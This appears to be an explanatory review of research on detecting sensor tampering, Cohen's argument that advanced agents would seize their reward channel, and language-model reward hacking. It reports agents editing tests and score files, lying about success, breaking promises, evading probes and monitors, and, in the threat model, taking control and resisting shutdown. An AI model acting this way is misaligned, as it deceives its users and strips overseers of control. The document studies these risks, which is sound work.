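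In the simplest of the four datasets, the model reads a short Python program. A list called the vault contains a Diamond object, and two pieces of code, a protector and a robber, act on the vault. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether a printed description of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

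Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, all the measurements are positive because the event did happen. The data come in two parts:

- The *trusted* examples contain no tampering, so their measurements always match the truth. For the diamond, they use only 29 simple templates for the robber's and protector's actions.
- The *untrusted* examples also use 76 harder templates, some of which can produce fakes. Of the 20,000 in the training set, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives, but the detector's training data don't reveal which are which.

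Roger and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also trained detectors on the true labels to estimate the highest score a method could reach.

Most of their methods use a *probe*, a simple formula that computes one number from the model's internal activations. The probe for evidence of tampering learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. A disagreement may mean that somebody fooled one sensor but missed another. They hope that successful tampering produces similar activations, so that the probe will flag it even when all the measurements agree.

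The "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fakes look stranger than real successes. Another probe removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then learns from the trusted examples.

The results varied a good deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Event to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
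| Stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | An auditor's three checks on the bank account | Three probes beat the baselines |
| Text | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Signs of the three edits | Two probes beat the baselines |
| Programs | A program does what its description asks | Test cases | No method beat the simplest baselines |

On the diamond task, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and the dirtiness probe scored 0.91, so even the better probe ranked a fake above a real success about 7% of the time. A fourth method, which retrains the model itself, scored 0.89. Roger and colleagues also tested a version with half of that method left out, and it scored 0.90, so the full method probably didn't work for the reason they intended.

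The paper is inconsistent about how close the other methods came to the detector trained on true diamond labels. Its results section reports that none came close, but its summary reports that four did. For the stories, the true-label detector was almost perfect, and the other methods were well below it. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so they ranked fakes above real successes more often than not.

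The diamond result may also be weaker evidence of the model's understanding than it seems. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores barely changed. They took this as a hint that the models mostly found patterns in the data without using their knowledge of Python. Because a program had assembled the examples from templates, those patterns might not exist in other data.

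### Later attempts to read a model's knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides 12 datasets and models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes on the models' middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. So a model's activations can still contain the true answer when its output is false, at least when experimenters have trained it to give false answers.

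In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried to find such cases without knowing in advance what the error would be. Their detectors flag inputs on which the model's internal features differ substantially from those in its training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all tasks and models. Johnston and colleagues suggest the approach may be good enough for low-stakes uses.

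*Claim Laundering* (2026) studies a case closer to the vault, in which agents that operate phones and online shops base their decisions on a record of what they have done, even when the record is wrong. On phone screens where the record claimed success, the open models' own scores for whether the last step had worked reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61. Probes of the models' internal states reached 0.77 to 1.00, but that range covers every kind of state in every environment, so it can't be compared directly with the models' own scores. On phones, the probes reached 0.77 to 0.80, while a classifier that read only the screen's text reached 0.59.

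A probe trained on ten labeled phone episodes outperformed the model's own score, and the probes also worked on apps they hadn't been trained on. But someone had to label those episodes by what really happened, which is possible on a phone because an experimenter can check whether a message was sent. ELK is about cases where nobody can check, and a probe trained on labels from easier cases may fail there for the same reasons a reporter might.

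A probe can also be unnecessary. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES to every question about validity and was therefore right exactly half the time. Before choosing a word, a language model gives each possible word a number. The difference between this model's numbers for YES and NO ranked valid cases above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, without any probe, so the information was present in the model's output and was lost only in the final choice of a word.

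Some probes need no labels. They look for a feature that obeys the rules of logic, for example by giving opposite values to a statement and its negation. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) mentions the objection that these probes may find whatever feature is most prominent in the model, whether or not it is the model's knowledge. The feature "a person would believe this" also obeys the rules of logic reasonably well, so such a probe could be another human simulator.

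*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, from weak to strong, then asks at deployment for the behavior that an ideal evaluator would approve. This could work if the model generalizes to an evaluator who knows what really happened. But it might instead generalize to one who is merely very attentive, like the imagined person who checks the camera for all hundred weaknesses.

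### From a report to a training signal

A reliable reporter would change what the system is trained to achieve, because the reward would depend on the modeled event rather than the forecast image. A tank robot that scores actions by the forecast image prefers Photo. If it scores them by a direct translator's report of whether the predictor represents the water as above the line, it prefers Fill. Nobody has to recognize the photograph or define water in the predictor's terms.

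Roger and colleagues propose a more modest version, in which a detector removes the reward from runs that look like tampering. Some tampering early in training would be acceptable if the detector eventually eliminated it. They expect this to work only for concrete results that people can measure soon after the action. The method could show whether a power plant is really generating electricity, but not whether a piece of research will be useful in ten years.

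Once the score depends on a detector, however, the system has a reason to find plans that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples and did not test this. With one way of setting the threshold for their best diamond probe, 3.8% of the fakes got through. If a planner could choose among 100 different fakes, and the probe's errors on them were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

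1 − 0.962¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The REALab agent that learned to nudge its blocks a little at a time had found such a gap in its detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* also cites work in which researchers adjusted a model's activations until a probe no longer detected any harmful behavior, although the behavior continued.

The model may also lack the fact that a reporter is meant to read. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge but don't define it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably varies with the fact, and that this improves the predictor's forecasts. The tank robot with a photograph glued over its lens before training would lack this sign, because tracking the water would not improve its forecasts.

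This is why Roger and colleagues wanted several measurements that all depend on the same event. Working out whether the diamond is there would help a model predict its shine, its hardness and its description. They admit that their dataset of programs may lack this property. A model can predict whether a program will pass its tests by looking for errors in the lines that the tests run, without checking whether the whole program is correct.

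Even when the predictor contains the fact, it may represent it in a form people can't easily use. A predictor that tracks every point in space still has something that corresponds to a diamond in a room. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about predictors whose internal workings don't neatly match human concepts, and they note that much of what goes on inside large language models already looks like that.

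A tampering detector can also give the wrong answer about the event. If somebody covers the lens of a camera pointed at a full tank with a photograph of a full tank, the camera's measurements are falsified, but the water is still above the line. Roger and colleagues left the corresponding diamond cases out of their test set, because detecting either the tampering or the diamond would remove the incentive to tamper. Their scores therefore don't show whether a probe detected the diamond or only signs of tampering.

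The difference matters when someone other than the AI interferes with the sensors. Suppose a vandal tries to tape a photograph over the tank's camera, and the robot stops him and fills the tank. The predictor may still represent a way the readings could have disagreed, much as it would if the robot had put up the photograph itself. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that probing for evidence of tampering can't distinguish these cases. Training against such a probe could therefore penalize a robot for defending its camera.

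## When two world models explain the same rewards, 2022 to 2026

Training labels can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator unless somebody labels a case in which their answers differ. An agent that receives rewards while it acts can face a similar ambiguity about where its reward comes from, but it can itself create a case in which the possible explanations predict different rewards. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne used this to argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably experiment with its reward channel, discover that it could control its reward, and then compete with people for the resources to keep that control.

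### The box and the camera

Cohen explained their example in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so the designers don't have to worry about measuring the wrong thing. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

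Two models explain every reward it has received so far:

- In the *distal model*, the reward equals the number on the box.
- In the *proximal model*, the reward equals the number the camera sees.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched. Other models also fit, such as one in which the reward equals the number the camera sends down the wire. The names come from the philosophical problem of distal content, which the frog and the fly illustrate.

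The agent has a percept goal, as AIXI does, because it maximizes the reward it receives. The distal and proximal models are rival bridge hypotheses about that reward. An agent certain of the distal model tries to improve the world, since it believes that is the only way to raise the number on the box, while an agent certain of the proximal model tries to control what the camera sees.

### The test and the six assumptions

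The agent can put a piece of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the number on the paper is 0.9. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, because the designers connected its reward to the camera, so it discards the distal model.

The argument from the box to a catastrophe rests on six numbered assumptions, which Cohen restates in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk):

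| | Assumption | Step that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do. | The agent thinks of both models. |
| 2 | An advanced agent probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. | It looks for a test when the answer is worth having. |
| 3 | An advanced agent probably has no large built-in bias toward the distal model and against the proximal one. | It takes the proximal model seriously before any test. |
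| 4 | Under both models, a test that separates them costs little. | It runs the test. |
| 5 | If people can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with enough different actions available. | Some way of taking lasting control of the reward exists. |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any game it is possible to win. | People fail to stop it. |

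Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. The agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good as the therapist at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it.

The fourth assumption is plausible because the number on the paper doesn't need to be high. If the box shows 0.60, a paper with 0.61 written on it distinguishes the two models just as well as a higher number would, and the agent loses only the time it takes to put the paper up. Cohen adds that anyone who says the agent would lose too much by running the test is claiming that this is true of every version of the test, which is hard to show when the agent is smarter than we are.

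### When the test is worth its cost

Cohen describes two extremes. The agent shouldn't test the models if it considers one a billion times more probable than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. It should test them if they are about equally plausible, the test would sacrifice little reward, and the agent will be acting for a long time.

A hypothetical calculation covers the cases in between. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the proximal model, *c* the reward it loses by running the test, and *T* the number of turns left after it. Honest work earns *r* per turn under either model. If the proximal model is true, an agent that controls what the camera sees can earn 1 per turn.

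Without the test, the agent works honestly and expects *rT*. With it, the agent expects

*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *rT* − *c*.

The test is therefore worth its cost when

***p* × (1 − *r*) × *T* > *c*.**

Say that honest work earns 0.8 per turn and that the test uses up one turn, so *c* is also 0.8. An agent that gives the proximal model a probability of 1% should run the test if more than 400 turns remain. For other horizons, the smallest probability that justifies the test is:

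| Turns remaining | Probability of the proximal model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.000004 |
| 4 billion | 0.000000001 |

The last row shows that odds of a billion to one don't rule out a test if the agent plans far enough ahead. At one turn per second, 4 billion turns take about 127 years.

The bias needed to violate the third assumption therefore grows with the agent's horizon. With AIXI's weights, a probability of 0.000004 corresponds to a proximal model about 18 bits longer than the distal one. Each time the horizon doubles, the designers need one more bit of bias to prevent the test.

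The calculation assumes that the agent can keep what it gains. If it instead keeps control of the camera only with probability *k*, and otherwise people switch it off and it earns nothing more, then taking control is worth *kT* and honest work is worth *rT*. Even an agent that knows the proximal model is true then takes control only if *k* exceeds *r*. If *r* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.5, the agent keeps working and has no reason to test which model is true, so it behaves like an agent that believes the distal model.

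### Guarding the camera

An agent that has ruled out the distal model and can tamper with the camera's input without being stopped wants the camera to record a 1 for as long as possible. It has to keep the paper in place and the camera running, and stop people from interfering with either. The agent is then protecting a faked input, since the camera no longer provides any information about the box.

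Putting up the paper and locking the door might seem to be enough. When one of the podcast's hosts suggested this, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An agent that maximizes reward will take any action that raises its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure would cost it everything, that improvement is worth

(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × 1,000,000 years = 0.9 years

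of full reward, or about eleven months. People usually stop adding precautions well before this point because effort and energy matter to them for other reasons. The agent's reward doesn't include those reasons.

The host also asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite the memory cell that stores its reward, which seems easier than building a defense against comets. Cohen answered that somebody would notice the edit and shut the computer down. The agent would therefore have to secure the computer too, which would require the same power over its surroundings. An agent that believes its reward depends on what the camera sees also has no reason to expect more reward from changing its own code. And once it is almost certain of full reward, opening up its computer would be a needless risk.

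### From a guarded camera to a catastrophe

This threatens people's lives only if the agent needs a lot of power and can get it. Cohen's fifth and sixth assumptions concern whether it can get that power. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the result as a contest over resources such as energy, in which the agent leaves people none for growing food. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner.

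The second possibility holds only if the agent can use nearly any additional energy to make its reward slightly safer. If protection stopped improving at some point, or if the agent valued distant rewards much less than near ones, it could leave the remaining energy to people.

The agent also has to stay undetected until nobody can stop it. Cohen doesn't think an off switch would help much, because the agent could first start another program that gains power on its behalf. That program would keep securing the original agent's reward even after the original was switched off. He is equally doubtful about using somewhat less advanced agents as guards. If they would also take control of their own rewards given the chance, the most advanced agent could offer to secure everyone's reward, and they would have no reason to refuse.

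On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen doubted that a weaker agent would cause a smaller version of the problem, because people would switch it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad. But for *k* to exceed *r*, the agent needs only a good chance of keeping its gains, and it may have that without controlling the world if nobody is watching. The standard agents in REALab carried away their blocks without any larger plan, and language-model agents have since altered their own tests and scores.

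An agent that was certain of the distal model might also seek power, to make sure that the number on the magic box stayed high. This would be good by definition, because the box can't be wrong. If a person typed in the number instead, to show how satisfied she was, an agent that believed its reward came from her satisfaction would have to consider whether she wanted it to take over.

Cohen's essay attaches probabilities to all this, on the condition that someone deploys human-level AI by 2070. He deliberately chose optimistic figures and added up the routes to survival as if no two could occur together:

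| Route to survival | Cohen's optimistic figure |
|---|---|
| Governments successfully enforce laws against such agents | 20% |
| One group stops everyone else from deploying them | 28% |
| Hardly anybody builds one carelessly | 3% |
| Every such agent happens to violate at least one assumption | 10% |
| **Total** | **61%** |

That leaves at least 39% for catastrophe. The figures are his own judgments, and he supports them with argument, not data. Someone who thinks the third assumption usually fails would put the last route far above 10%.

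### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent during training but need not become the agent's goal. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it eats pizza. Turner would call it a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Training may instead produce a robot that likes pizza and never thinks about the reward. By his definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward anywhere in its network.

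In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more probable without learning a model of the world. Cohen's agent learns such a model and plans with it, so the objection does not apply directly to that agent. The two still disagree about large neural networks, because Cohen expects that a network that becomes good enough at getting reward will have learned something like hypothesis testing, whatever method trains it.

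Cohen's main reply concerns an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what raises the score, and the rest raising it. He considers this the same as deliberately pursuing reward. An agent that learned to do this in games would at least consider doing it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

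The reply shows that a very capable agent has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what to do, but not that it wants the evidence for its own sake. A player who takes the score as a sign of having played well learns nothing from a score she typed in herself, while a player who wants the number is happy to type it in. Training could produce either kind of player, depending on whether it gives the agent a strong bias toward the thing being scored. This is Cohen's third assumption again, as he accepts. He would describe a critic's agent that "just wants to win at chess" as having an enormous bias toward the model in which reward comes from winning.

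The critics also point out that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems. Cohen answers that this would be good evidence only if all human motives came from reinforcement learning. He gives sexual attraction as a counterexample, because people feel it before any experience could have rewarded it. The critics had argued that genes can't directly attach fear to a learned concept such as death, because they can't easily locate that concept in the brain. Cohen agrees that this seems hard, but says genes evidently do this for the concept of a potential partner.

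A similar objection compares training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making that their conscious aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and tests each change only on real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a world model can generate imaginary cases and correct an agent's behavior before they occur.

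### A simpler model, or a test that never happens

For some agents, the distal model is clearly simpler. An agent that has only seen chess positions can explain its rewards by assuming that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward. The proximal model has to describe a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen agrees that such an agent would probably never seriously consider the proximal model.

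Cohen expects the advantage to shrink for agents that work in the physical world. Their models already have to include computers and cameras, so the idea that the reward comes from the camera requires only a few more bits. Some valuable work takes place in small artificial worlds, such as AlphaTensor's search for faster ways to multiply matrices. But he thinks a very advanced agent could choose such problems for itself, so its owners would have little reason to confine it to one.

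Designers could try to make the proximal model more complex. One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But someone has to send that message, perhaps by pressing a button, and the proximal model can then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which also fits the new data. This change adds some complexity to the proximal model and none to the distal one. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether many such changes could add enough.

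An agent might also never run the test, even if it could represent both models. *Reward Function Design* notes that in actor-critic systems, which train one part to choose actions and another to estimate their value, a complex plan is scored by the learned estimate rather than the reward itself. Training makes the estimate resemble the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones, which may include putting a sheet of paper over the lens. If the estimate for covering the lens is low, the agent doesn't do it, and the reward never corrects the estimate. Random exploration or an accident could still lead the agent to cover the lens and discover what reward follows.

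Many agents also stop learning when training ends. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes learning what to aim for from choosing actions, and points out that an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions after deployment. Such an agent could put up the paper and see the camera's number change without becoming more likely to do it again. Cohen acknowledges that he should have stated separately that a test must be possible. He treats an impossible test as having infinite cost, which violates his fourth assumption. But he expects developers to want agents that keep learning, because many jobs require it.

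### Designs that might escape

Cohen lists several kinds of agent for which at least one assumption may fail:

| Design | Why it might not take control | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic agent, which counts only its next few rewards | A test takes up too much of the time it cares about | 4 |
| Boxed Myopic AI, which works in a sealed room with its operator | It can't affect the outside world before its last reward | 5 |
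| Pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst plausible model | It avoids plans that could turn out badly | 2 |
| Quantilizer, which picks at random among the better actions a person might take | It doesn't search for the single best plan | 2 |
| Agent that no longer sees its rewards | No test can separate the models | 4 |

In Boxed Myopic AI, the agent can only display text to the operator, and it counts only the rewards it receives before the operator opens the door to leave. It can still learn from all its previous sessions. After leaving, the operator tells everyone else what the agent said. The agent might deceive the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would have no reason to start anything that would bring rewards only after the door opens. A clock can't replace the door, because if the agent's rewards stop after an hour but it could break the clock within an hour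 and a half, its horizon may be longer than the designers think.

Unlike the agent in the earlier calculation, the pessimistic agent refuses the test however many turns remain, because it judges the test by the distal model, under which the test loses 0.8 and gains nothing. It keeps refusing only while the distal model stays plausible. Glare on the box might make the program misread 0.60 as 0.80, and if the reward follows the misreading, the agent gets evidence for the proximal model without having tested anything.

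An agent that no longer sees its rewards has to act on both models at once. With a probability of 1% for the proximal model and honest work worth 0.8, keeping a 1 in front of the camera adds

0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.002

to its expected reward per turn. It puts up the paper if doing so lowers the number on the box by less than about 0.002. Cohen describes an agent that spends vast resources on protecting the paper and vast resources on improving the world. He thinks that this might be safe, since rewards can't exceed 1 and neither aim can therefore outweigh the other without limit.

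Three earlier proposals similarly limit what an agent can learn about its goal. Shah's agent (2019) infers its goal from how people had arranged the world before it started. Hadfield-Menell's agent (2017) treats the reward in its training environment as a clue to an unseen reward that applies everywhere. Everitt's agent (2018) uses only the rewards it would have received under a fixed, safe policy. That policy presumably never covers the camera, so the agent never gets evidence that would favor the proximal model. Cohen considers Everitt's proposal the most likely of the three to work as intended, although nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

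He is less hopeful about Everitt and colleagues' remedy for input tampering, because he thinks it needs an accurate model of the environment, which nobody can write by hand for the real world. But he thinks an agent with a world model has no reason to tamper with a reward function it already knows. The agent doesn't need to learn a model of that function, so it doesn't have to represent the function as something its actions could change.

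Cohen also considers reading the agent's plans from its world model. If the designers never give a reward above 0.9, an agent that predicts a reward of 1 is predicting that it will take control. The designers can then shut it down and destroy the computer. This protects people but doesn't produce a safe agent. If the designers instead train the agent to avoid plans with suspiciously high predicted rewards, it can take control and give itself a slightly lower reward.

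### An inaccurate score

The magic box's number is always right, which real designers can't guarantee for their own reward signals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that optimizes a proxy reward *r̂*, which approximates the designer's true reward *r*\*. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Designers often get a proxy by training a neural network to predict which of two options a person would choose.

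The framework assumes that *r̂* is independent of the environment once *r*\* is given, so someone who knows what the designer wants learns nothing more about the world from the proxy. For the tank, this would mean that the designer didn't adjust the scoring rule to account for how easy this particular lens is to cover.

The agent in this framework optimizes a function of outcomes, so it doesn't have to infer from its rewards which physical event produces them. Cohen's agent does have to infer this, and it can go wrong even when the displayed score is perfect. A system trained on people's choices could have both problems, because the network that predicts those choices may be inaccurate and its output still has to reach the agent through a physical channel.

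## Language-model agents that alter their tests and scores, 2024 to 2026

A coding agent's score also passes through a chain of parts, and the agent can often edit some of them. The agent is a language model that writes programs and runs them on a computer. Another program tests its work and records a score, sometimes on the same computer. The tank robot's situation carries over like this:

| | Tank robot | Coding agent |
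|---|---|---|
| World | The water in the tank | A program that does what its users need |
| Sensor | The camera | The tests |
| Register | The memory location that holds a 1 or a 0 | The file that holds the test results or the score |
| Fill | Open the valve | Write a working program |
| Photo | Cover the lens with a picture | Write a program that passes these tests and does nothing else |
| Write | Set the register to 1 | Change the recorded score |

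Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for the last two actions and for any other way of getting a high score that the designers did not intend.

A language model by itself only produces text. A second program, the runtime, carries out the commands in that text and sends back the results as text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between the two after Descartes. The model learns about anything beyond the boundary, including test results, only through text from the runtime. This design doesn't make the model a Cartesian agent in its beliefs. Unlike Bensinger's Alice, which had no way to represent its own tapes as objects in the world, a language model has read a great deal about tests, graders and language models, and can treat its scorer as one more program on the computer.

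The register also works differently here. During training, the score goes to an algorithm that adjusts the model, and the model may never read it. In an evaluation, the score adjusts nothing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) stresses that models get no reward for their scores on its tests, so cheating there is evidence of what they learned in training. (METR is an organization that measures what AI systems can do.)

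A model that pursues a high score is therefore usually pursuing something it doesn't perceive. By the definitions used for the tank robot, it has a world goal, and the relevant part of the world is the grader's verdict. Forging its own view of the verdict wouldn't help it reach that goal, but learning how the grader works could.

### Three explanations for one cheat

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts lists, and the agent writes one that recognizes the test lists and prints stored answers. The agent may have a goal about the score and do whatever the grader will accept. It may instead have a goal about the task but wrongly believe that the user only wants these tests to pass. Or training may have reinforced similar tricks, and the agent repeats them out of habit without representing the score at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and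 colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests and never reasons about reward.

In this comparison, a goal is a way of predicting behavior. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly treats an AI's "motivation" as a model of its inputs and outputs, without claiming that anything inside the AI resembles a motivation or a belief.

The explanations predict different responses to a change in the situation:

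| Change | Goal about the score | Goal about the task, mistaken belief | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that the cheat is unwelcome | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The model comes to believe that the grader rejects the cheat | Stops | Continues, unless it takes the grader's rule as a sign of what the user wants | Continues |
| Only a new kind of cheat would work | Looks for one | Looks for one only if it thinks the user would accept it | Doesn't look |

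### When the user objects

METR tried the first of these changes on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It gave the model a programming task on which o3 often cheated, added different instructions, and ran each version 20 times. It then counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the percentages, which correspond to these counts:

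| Added to the task | Plans to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| A request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| A request not to cheat | 16 |
| A request not to reward hack | 14 |
| A statement that researchers would use the result against Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. But if o3 had cheated only because it misunderstood the user, it should have cheated much less after any of these requests, and it did not.

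METR also questioned o3 later about one of its cheating plans. In 10 out of 10 attempts, the model answered that the plan did not adhere to the user's intention. This shows that o3 could recognize the cheat, but not that this recognition affected its choice of plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating *was* what the user intended, so a mistaken belief about the user's intention may explain some of its cheating.

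The agent made a different sort of mistake in a task based on programming contests. It often assumed that the contest answers were somewhere on the computer and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the behavior looked like something the model had picked up in training. A habit explains the behavior well, and so does a goal of scoring well combined with a false belief that the answers were on the computer.

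How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3's access to the whole scoring program on RE-Bench contributed to the difference, but those tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different software around the model. People who did the same tasks could earn more money with a better score, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions did so.

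### Habits that spread

Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, so a model can learn a habit of cheating without making reward its goal, as one would expect from Turner's argument about reward. If the model has learned only a habit, it should cheat mainly in situations like those that produced the habit.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a counterexample in a study of reward hacking in production training. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack drastically increased the rates of other misbehavior, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and others, had investigated reward tampering by language models. Højmark and colleagues cite both works for the extreme case, in which a model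 tries to seize the reward process.

Anthropic also tested a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still gets rewards for cheating, but it misbehaves less in other ways. If training only strengthened the rewarded actions, the permission should make little difference, so what the model learns apparently depends on whether it believes the cheat is forbidden. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

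Models also misbehave where there is no test to pass. Rogero describes a study by the research organization Transluce that searched real users' coding sessions for agents that lied about having succeeded or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both in one collection of sessions and rated nearly 2% of those sessions as severe. A habit carried over from training could explain this behavior, and so could a goal of getting a grader's approval, if the model treated the user as the grader.

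### Editing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried the second change in the table of explanations, altering what a model believes its grader rewards. In the terms used for the tank robot, they edited the model's bridge hypothesis about the score.

In a constructed example of such an edit, one copy of the tank robot learns that its score comes from the camera image, and another learns that an inspector measures the water directly.

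| Robot | The score comes from the image | The score comes from the water |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a high score | Photo | Fill |
| Wants water above the line | Fill | Fill |
| Has a habit of using Photo | Photo | Photo |
| Wants to please the owner, and infers his wishes from the scoring rule | Photo | Fill |

The first and last robots behave identically. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favors a certain style of programming. The model concluded that the leadership endorsed the law, and adopted the style.

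They therefore teach each model two beliefs at once, one about the grader and an opposite one about somebody else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. Let *f* be a feature of the model's work, such as single quotation marks in a program, and ¬*f* its opposite. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* wants *f* and the other party *D* wants ¬*f*. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature, the measure is

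*R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants ¬*f*) − *R*(*G* wants ¬*f*, *D* wants *f*).

If 70% of the first copy's programs use single quotation marks and 20% of the second copy's do, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both parties scores 0, and one that sides with *D* scores below 0.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models suspect a test. In one run, a model wrote that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what the two parties want. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so that the model could not simply imitate one.

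To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model, which already leaned toward the grader.

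### Promises that depended on the grader

The main experiments used checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different stages of a training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Over the run, the average gap grew in conflicts where the grader was one of the two parties, but changed comparatively little in conflicts between users, the leadership and European law. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

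Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test, this time for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its programming task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
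|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | **87%** | **9%** |

Reversing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report.

A model that habitually finished the task by any means would have broken promises in both columns. One that aimed to do what OpenAI's leadership wants would have broken more of them in the right-hand column. Flaws in the documents might have biased the results toward the grader, but both checkpoints learned from the same documents, so those flaws would not explain the increase from one checkpoint to the other.

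Evidence more directly related to score tampering than broken promises comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to change the files that tested their work. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the unmodified originals a choice between two ways of building a list. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

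A model that has only learned to alter test files has no reason to respond to a grader's preference for one kind of loop, so the first model seems to have learned something broader. The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker, and a narrow habit may account for more of its cheating. The invented documents were also about OpenAI, so they may have less effect on a model from another company.

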